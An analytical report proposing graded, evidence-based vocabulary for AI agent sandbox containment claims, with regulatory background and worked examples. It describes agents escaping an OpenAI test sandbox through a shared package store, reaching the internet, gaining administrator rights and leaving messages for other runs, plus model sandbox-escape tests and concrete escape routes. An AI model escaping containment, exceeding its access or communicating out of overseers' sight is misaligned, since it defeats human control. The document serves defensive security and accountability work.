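| Open-source software that its developers do not make money from | No, though organisations that support such projects for commercial use have lighter duties |
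| A laboratory's own test environment, not supplied to anyone | No |

The last row would exclude the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. The open-source row also matters because a company that builds a free component into a paid runtime is responsible for the security of the finished product.

The Act also lists "important" products, including hypervisors and container runtimes, that need a stricter assessment before sale. Containing one of these does not by itself put a coding agent on the list. A company that sells a hypervisor may therefore face a stricter assessment than a company whose agent runs inside it.

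### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. At the time, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

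Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with board reviews and standards for their controls to follow in January. Until those standards appear, nobody can tell how closely an auditor will have to examine sandboxes.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. In the Zoom and GoDaddy orders, the FTC kept the power to reject an assessor and to demand the underlying documents.

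The standards will matter as much as the choice of auditor. If they require only that a company have network controls, OpenAI's test environment might have passed in early July 2026. An auditor required to try reaching the internet through every service the agents could use would have been more likely to find the way out.

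## A graded vocabulary tied to evidence

Auditors, buyers and developers would disagree less about containment claims if the words in them had fixed meanings. The vocabulary below is a proposal that no developer or standards body has adopted. It gives each boundary of an agent runtime an evidence grade, which shows what kind of evidence there is that the boundary holds, not how strong the boundary is. Until someone attacks it, a well-built microVM gets a lower grade than a mediocre one that has survived a serious attack.

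Most scales for sandboxes grade mechanisms or settings. Singapore's label for smart home devices is a closer precedent because it partly grades evidence. Under the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025), manufacturers reach levels 1 and 2 by declaring that a device meets the requirements, and a laboratory reviews the paperwork without testing the device. Level 3 adds a laboratory scan of the device's software for known flaws and malware, and level 4 adds an attack on the device. The agency states that passing level 4 does not mean a device resists all attacks.

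Singapore's label gives the whole device one level, and the higher levels also require more of the manufacturer, so the label combines what a product does with how it was checked. An agent runtime needs a separate grade for each boundary because its boundaries can differ greatly in strength. UK AISI already separates host from network when it classifies isolation. The proposal uses five boundaries: the host, the network, files, credentials and other tenants (other customers, or other runs of the same test).

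### The grades

| Grade | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody has confirmed that a control is on, or nobody has examined this route |
| Configured | The developer has confirmed, on a running sandbox, that the control is on |
| Checked | Somebody tried the forbidden actions in the shipped default and the sandbox refused them, while permitted actions still worked |
| Attack-tested | Named testers or models tried to cross the boundary and failed, and the developer published their budget and results |
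| Independently attack-tested | An outside party did the same, chose its own methods and was free to publish what it found |

Developers sometimes leave a route, such as a shared folder, open on purpose. That route has no boundary to grade, so the claim should list it as "open".

The line between "configured" and "checked" follows a distinction in AI Engineer's guide. A policy file proves only that somebody wrote a policy, so "configured" requires the effective configuration, which shows what the runtime accepted. "Checked" requires a negative test showing that a forbidden action failed under stated conditions. Firecracker's developers publish such a test for their system-call filter. It makes permitted calls, then changes the restricted arguments and checks that the filter rejects the calls.

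An evaluation by LatticeFlow AI, which publishes assessments of AI systems, shows why the two grades need different names. It covers Anthropic's hosted agents and reads the environment's configuration from Anthropic's service. If the environment is set to "cloud", the agent gets full marks for containing both root privileges and file access, on the ground that Anthropic enforces the boundary from outside. If the environment is self-hosted, the evaluation stops with an error, because LatticeFlow AI holds that nobody can verify isolation there without a penetration test. The same reasoning applies to the cloud environment, where Anthropic's boundary may well be good but a configuration setting is evidence only for "configured".

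A developer has to try specific actions before using the label "checked". Most of the tests below come from AI Engineer's guide. The host row and the address lookup test are based on failures in earlier products.

| Boundary | Forbidden actions to try |
|---|---|
| Host | Open the Docker socket, the host's devices and services that run on the host |
| Network | Connect to a bare internet address, a private address and the cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials; follow a redirect to a forbidden site; look up an unapproved address |
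| Files | Read a path outside the shared folder, directly and through a symbolic link; export an oversized archive |
| Credentials | Read the secret; use an expired permission; request another customer's data |
| Other tenants | Leave a marker in one sandbox and search for it from another, both at the same time and afterwards |

A containment test needs to pair each forbidden action with a permitted one. If the sandbox's network is down, every forbidden connection will fail, and a test that doesn't also try a permitted connection would count that as a pass.

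"Attack-tested" can describe anything from a small effort to a large one, so the grade should always appear with the attack budget. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that "none of our offensive agents have escaped their intended sandbox boundaries". A claim like this would support the grade only if it came with the models used, the number of runs, the budget per run and the version attacked. The same attackers must also have escaped from a copy with a planted weakness.

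An outside test can be less informative than the developer's own. A firm that spends two days with an old model will probably learn less than the developer's team would in a month with the newest, but the firm has less reason to stop early or keep quiet. The developer will usually pay for the outside test, as Microsoft paid the laboratory that examined Windows 2000, so the published result should name who paid.

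### Proved, known broken and lapsed

"Proved" is a separate label that a boundary can carry alongside its grade. A proof applies to a mathematical model rather than the real machine that tests exercise, so the label must name the property and the main assumptions, for example "proved: the proxy's parser never writes outside its own memory, assuming that the compiler and processor work as modelled". A boundary with that label and no tests would read "untested; proved", followed by the property. This is accurate because the parser can be correct even if nobody has switched the proxy on.

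"Known broken" means that somebody has shown a way across the boundary in the stated version and configuration. It overrides every other grade, including a better one from an earlier test. When the developer repairs the flaw, the boundary returns to "configured" and needs new evidence for any higher grade. A repair is not evidence that the boundary now holds, since fixes in vm2 and runc have failed.

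"Lapsed" means that the boundary once earned a grade but the evidence no longer applies. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar word for cryptographic modules, the parts of products that do the encryption. NIST's *Validated Modules* marks a certificate "historical" when it is more than five years old or when the rules have changed. Government agencies should not put such a module in a new system, though they may keep using it in an old one if they accept the risk. A "revoked" certificate, by contrast, is no longer valid. "Lapsed" is likewise kept separate from "known broken" so that people retest a boundary when its evidence is old and stop using it when there is a working escape.

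Grades can lapse separately. If a much stronger model appears, an attack test with the older model is out of date, but the sandbox still blocks the actions that the "checked" tests tried. The boundary's label then becomes "checked; attack test lapsed". If the software that enforces the boundary changes, both grades lapse.

### Rules for using the grades

A grade has a definite meaning only if it states the adversary, the version and the date. The adversary model should give the attacker's starting point (usually code running as root inside the sandbox) and the skill and budget that the tests represent.

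**Any summary of containment strength should reflect the weakest reachable boundary.** A boundary is reachable if the adversary can attack it from the stated starting point and would gain something on the list of protected things. NIST used the same rule for its older cryptographic standard. Laboratories rated a module in 11 areas, and the overall rating was the lowest rating among the areas that had levels, according to NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents*. Certificates still listed each area, and NIST warned that the overall rating might not be the one that mattered most to a particular buyer. Agent runtime developers should likewise summarize by the weakest boundary and list each boundary separately. A user who keeps nothing secret on a machine may care little about a weak credential boundary, but the developer cannot know that when writing the summary.

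**A grade should lapse after a material change.** A change is material if it affects the software that enforces the boundary, the default settings, or any service the sandbox can reach. Under NIST's rules, a module moves to the historical list when a module it relies on does, whatever its own date. Similarly, a microVM's grade should lapse when its developer replaces the virtual machine monitor, even if the developer's own code is unchanged. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July incident that a single round of testing is not enough, because gaps often appear through human error or through several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks.

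**An attack test should lapse when a markedly stronger model is in use.** "Markedly stronger" is a matter of judgement, but a workable sign is that the new model can exploit a planted weakness that defeated the tested one. A fixed time limit is a useful backstop, since developers may not notice this sign or admit it. In the payment card industry, service providers that separate card data from the rest of their network must test that separation by attacking it at least every six months, and again after any change to how it works, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. Six months is probably too long for AI agents, given how far success rates on SandboxEscapeBench rose in less time than that, and three months would be safer.

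A developer who runs ten rounds of attacks and publishes only the one clean round is misleading buyers. The record should include every round against the stated version, with any escape, crash or unplanned route, and what the developer did about it. Singapore's scheme requires laboratories to record a successful attack in enough detail to reproduce it, but accepts a brief statement for a required test that the device passes. That is sensible for a manufacturer with flaws to fix, but a buyer also needs detail about the attacks that failed, because the value of a clean result depends almost entirely on how hard the testers tried.

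### A template and some phrases to avoid

The six parts of a containment claim fit into one entry per boundary, with the common details stated once at the top:

A containment claim should include the product, version, settings and date, along with the adversary's starting point, skill and budget. It should identify the component that forms the boundary, the action that component stops the adversary from taking, and the thing it protects. The evidence should have a grade and a record of who tested the boundary, how, how often and with what result. If a property was proved, the evidence should also include that property and the proof's assumptions. The claim should list what the adversary can do without crossing the boundary, and give the date it lapses and any change that would make it lapse earlier.

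Developers are more likely to leave the credentials entry vague than any other. METR's documentation for Hawk is a good model for writing it. METR identifies the runner, which sits outside the sandbox, as the trusted process and states that it holds a short-lived token and never the model provider's own key. A reader can see which component must resist attack and what an attacker would get by taking it over.

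Some common phrases are stronger than any evidence could support. A developer can still use them by adding the missing details, but the alternative in the right-hand column is usually shorter.

| Phrase | What is wrong with it | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Secure" | It names no protected thing and no adversary | "Sandboxed code cannot read host files outside the shared folder (checked, release 4.2)" |
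| "Fully isolated" | It covers every boundary, including those the developer opened | The boundaries by name, and the open routes |
| "Cannot escape" | It covers every future attacker | "Model X did not escape in 60 runs" |
| "No direct internet access" | Readers may not think of indirect access | "No internet connection of its own, but it can use these services, which have one" |
| "Formally verified" | It names no property | "Proved", with the property and assumptions |
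| "Tested and validated" | It names no tester, method or result | The grade, with its budget |

### A coding agent in a "fully isolated microVM"

In an invented example, a coding agent runs on the user's laptop, and its maker advertises that release 4.2 "runs in a fully isolated microVM". The agent has root inside a microVM with its own kernel. It can reach the internet only through a package proxy on the laptop, which should connect to two public package sites and the user's code repository. The proxy holds the user's repository token and adds it to approved requests. The agent can also change files in the user's project folder, which the microVM shares.

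Before each release, the maker automatically tries a set of forbidden actions against the network, the files and the laptop's own services. In November 2026, its security team also ran model X against the microVM 60 times, with 100 million tokens per run, and told it to read a file on the laptop. The model never succeeded, although it escaped from a copy with a planted flaw in 54 of 60 runs. The team switched the proxy off to keep the experiment simple.

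| Boundary | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Host, through the hypervisor and virtual devices | 60 attack runs, no escapes | Attack-tested |
| Host, through the package proxy | The proxy refused requests for the laptop's own services | Checked |
| Network | The proxy refused other destinations, and no connection worked without it | Checked |
| Files outside the project folder | The sandbox refused direct paths and symbolic links | Checked |
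| Files in the project folder | None needed, since the agent may change them | Open |
| Credentials | The maker confirmed that the token is outside the microVM, but nobody has tried to get it or misuse it | Configured |
| Other tenants | One user per laptop | Not applicable |

The host boundary as a whole is only "checked", not "attack-tested" as the maker would like, until the team repeats the 60 runs with the proxy on. The proxy also runs on the laptop and the agent can send it requests, but nobody has attacked it. An agent that took over the proxy would be on the host without having to break through the hypervisor, and would also have the repository token.

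A summary of the whole product can claim no more than "configured", because of the token, and has to mention the open folder. An accurate short statement would be:

> "The agent runs in a microVM on your computer. It can change your project files, and other programs may later run those files outside the microVM. We have confirmed that our other protections are on, but we have not tested all of them."

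The full statement takes longer to read, but a security engineer could act on it:

> This statement covers release 4.2 with default settings, as of 1 December 2026. We assume hostile code with root in the microVM, written by an attacker no more capable than model X with 100 million tokens per attempt. Host isolation is **checked**. The hypervisor, our virtual devices and our package proxy stop this code from running anything on your computer. Our own team ran model X 60 times against the hypervisor and devices and saw no escape; it escaped from a deliberately weakened copy 54 times. We have not attacked the proxy. Network isolation is **checked**. The proxy allows two package sites and your code repository, and refused every other destination we tried. The agent can still send data to the three permitted sites. File isolation is **checked** outside the project folder and **open** inside it,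 where the agent can read, change and delete anything, including scripts that your other software runs automatically. Credential isolation is **configured**. The proxy keeps your repository token outside the microVM, so the agent can use the token through the proxy but should not be able to read it. We have not tested this. This statement lapses on 1 March 2027, or earlier if we change the proxy, the virtual devices or the defaults, or if a markedly stronger model is in use.

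The 60 runs without an escape are consistent with an escape rate of up to about 5% per run, by the usual 95% bound. This is far from enough evidence to call even the product's best-tested route "fully isolated".

The maker can also use the table to decide what to do next. Trying to read the token from inside the microVM might take an afternoon, and if the attempt failed, the summary would move up from "configured" to "checked". Giving the agent a private copy of the project folder would close the largest hole. Another 600 runs against the hypervisor would take much more work and wouldn't change either of the two sentences users need most.

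### OpenAI's test environment in June 2026

The same grades apply to the environment from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. The table describes that environment as of 30 June 2026, eight days before the agents last got out, and uses only what someone at OpenAI had seen by then.

| Boundary | What OpenAI intended | Grade on 30 June | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A separate container for each run | Configured | OpenAI later said that staff had tested the sandbox, but gave no date or scope |
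| Network | No direct internet access; packages through Artifactory, and a web cache for some workloads | Known broken | An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May |
| Files and messages shared with other runs | Runs kept apart | Known broken | The same team saw agents using the message board, and responders saw it again on 27 June |
| Credentials | One Artifactory login, which many workloads shared | Configured | Agents had held administrator rights since 26 June, but staff did not find out until 5 July |

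Two boundaries were known to be broken, so no accurate summary could have been favourable. OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" in July. An accurate short statement for 30 June might have read: "Each agent has its own container and no direct internet connection. All of them share a package store, which agents have used to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. We have not closed either route."

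The message board is the more telling failure, because a simple, ordinary "checked" test of the boundary between runs would have exposed it. Anyone who logged in from a container and tried to save a file would have found the problem in minutes. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first wrote a file to the package store on 20 April, three weeks before the first message.

The rule on repairs would have mattered in July. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, the network boundary would have been rated only "configured". A test that measures hacking skill with safeguards off should require at least "attack-tested". Testers might not have found the next flaw, a zero-day, in time. But the agents needed only about a day, so a supervised attempt with the same model would have had a fair chance of finding it.

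Grades would not have fixed the communication problem, because the people maintaining them might have known as little about the message board as the leaders who handled the July outage. The "known broken" grade works only if the people who see a failure can change the label themselves.

### Objections

Grades may turn into badges, as the Orange Book's C2 did. TRUSTe's privacy seals for websites are a worse example. Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He attributes this to TRUSTe giving out seals without much checking, which made them most attractive to sites that needed to reassure visitors. The FTC (2015) also alleged that TRUSTe failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual recertifications it had promised.

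A printed expiry date would deal with missed renewals, because the grade would lapse unless somebody did the work to renew it. Separate grades for each boundary are also harder to reduce to a logo. Neither feature stops a careless or dishonest developer from claiming a grade it has not earned, and Edelman's result suggests that such developers would be among the most eager to try. Fixed definitions can at most make a false claim easier to disprove. Calling a runtime "attack-tested" when nobody had attacked it would be plainly false, which is harder to show for "sandboxed". This is only a partial answer, and it will be weaker still if marketing departments start to print "attack-tested" without the boundary or the budget.

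Another worry is that publishing weaknesses helps attackers, but most of the information in the template gives them little help. They can find out for themselves which folders a product shares, and the result of an attack test can be published without the method. Testers can also hold material back, as UK AISI did when it limited the public version of SandboxEscapeBench to known classes of weakness and kept a private set of tests for its own use.

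A boundary that is known to be broken and has no fix is hard to label, because publishing even the words "known broken" tells attackers where to look. A developer could instead mark the grade "lapsed" at once, which warns customers not to rely on the boundary without revealing why, and change the label to "known broken" when a fix is ready. However, "lapsed" sounds less urgent to customers than the truth. If attackers are already using the flaw, or if customers could protect themselves by changing a setting, the developer should say "known broken" immediately. Reasonable people will disagree about the cases in between.

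Small developers can fairly object to the cost, but mainly for the top two grades. "Checked" requires an automatic test suite, which a competent team can write in days. SandboxEscapeBench is free, though it covers only containers. Even outside assessment can be fairly cheap when the scope is narrow. Singapore's level 4 test should take a laboratory no more than 15 working days, including at least four for attacks the testers design themselves. GoBusiness' *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT (Level 3)* lists an application fee of $633 for a label that lasts up to three years, though the manufacturer must also hire a laboratory.

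A small developer can also build on tests of a component that it did not write, as long as it uses the same version and settings. But a NIST certificate covers only the module and the environment in which the laboratory tested it, and buyers have to check that the product uses that module for all its encryption. Likewise, even a thorough attack test of Firecracker would not cover the proxy and shared folders that a developer had added. Most small companies will still be unable to repeat an independent attack test every three months, so the vocabulary favours large companies at the top of the scale, and the best a small company can do is to publish an honest "checked".

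Many users will never read a table of boundaries, but they do respond to labels, or at least say they do. In a Singapore survey presented by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, 82% of consumers said they considered a security label, among other things, when buying a smart device. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) quotes the FTC's announcement of its case against TRUSTe: "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers". An inflated label most harms people who trust it without reading further, so the short statement has to be based on the weakest reachable boundary. The full version is for the few who will use it, such as corporate buyers, auditors and journalists, whose questions may keep the short statement accurate. Their scrutiny protects ordinary users only indirectly, and only for products that someone examines.

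The last objection, that no test covers future models, has no good answer. Expiry dates limit how long a developer can rely on an old result, but a new model can make the result obsolete the day after the test. The problem is worst inside the companies that build the models. Most of the July activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an attack test with the best public model might have made the sandbox look stronger than it was. A laboratory that evaluates an unreleased model should first have that model attack the sandbox, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do.

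Even then, the model may fail in the test and succeed later with more time or better luck. Anthropic's engineers accept that "some risk will always remain" and concentrate on limiting the damage an agent could do. Nobody can test a boundary against future attackers, so the safest course is to keep fewer credentials and less private data behind it and to let the sandbox reach fewer services.
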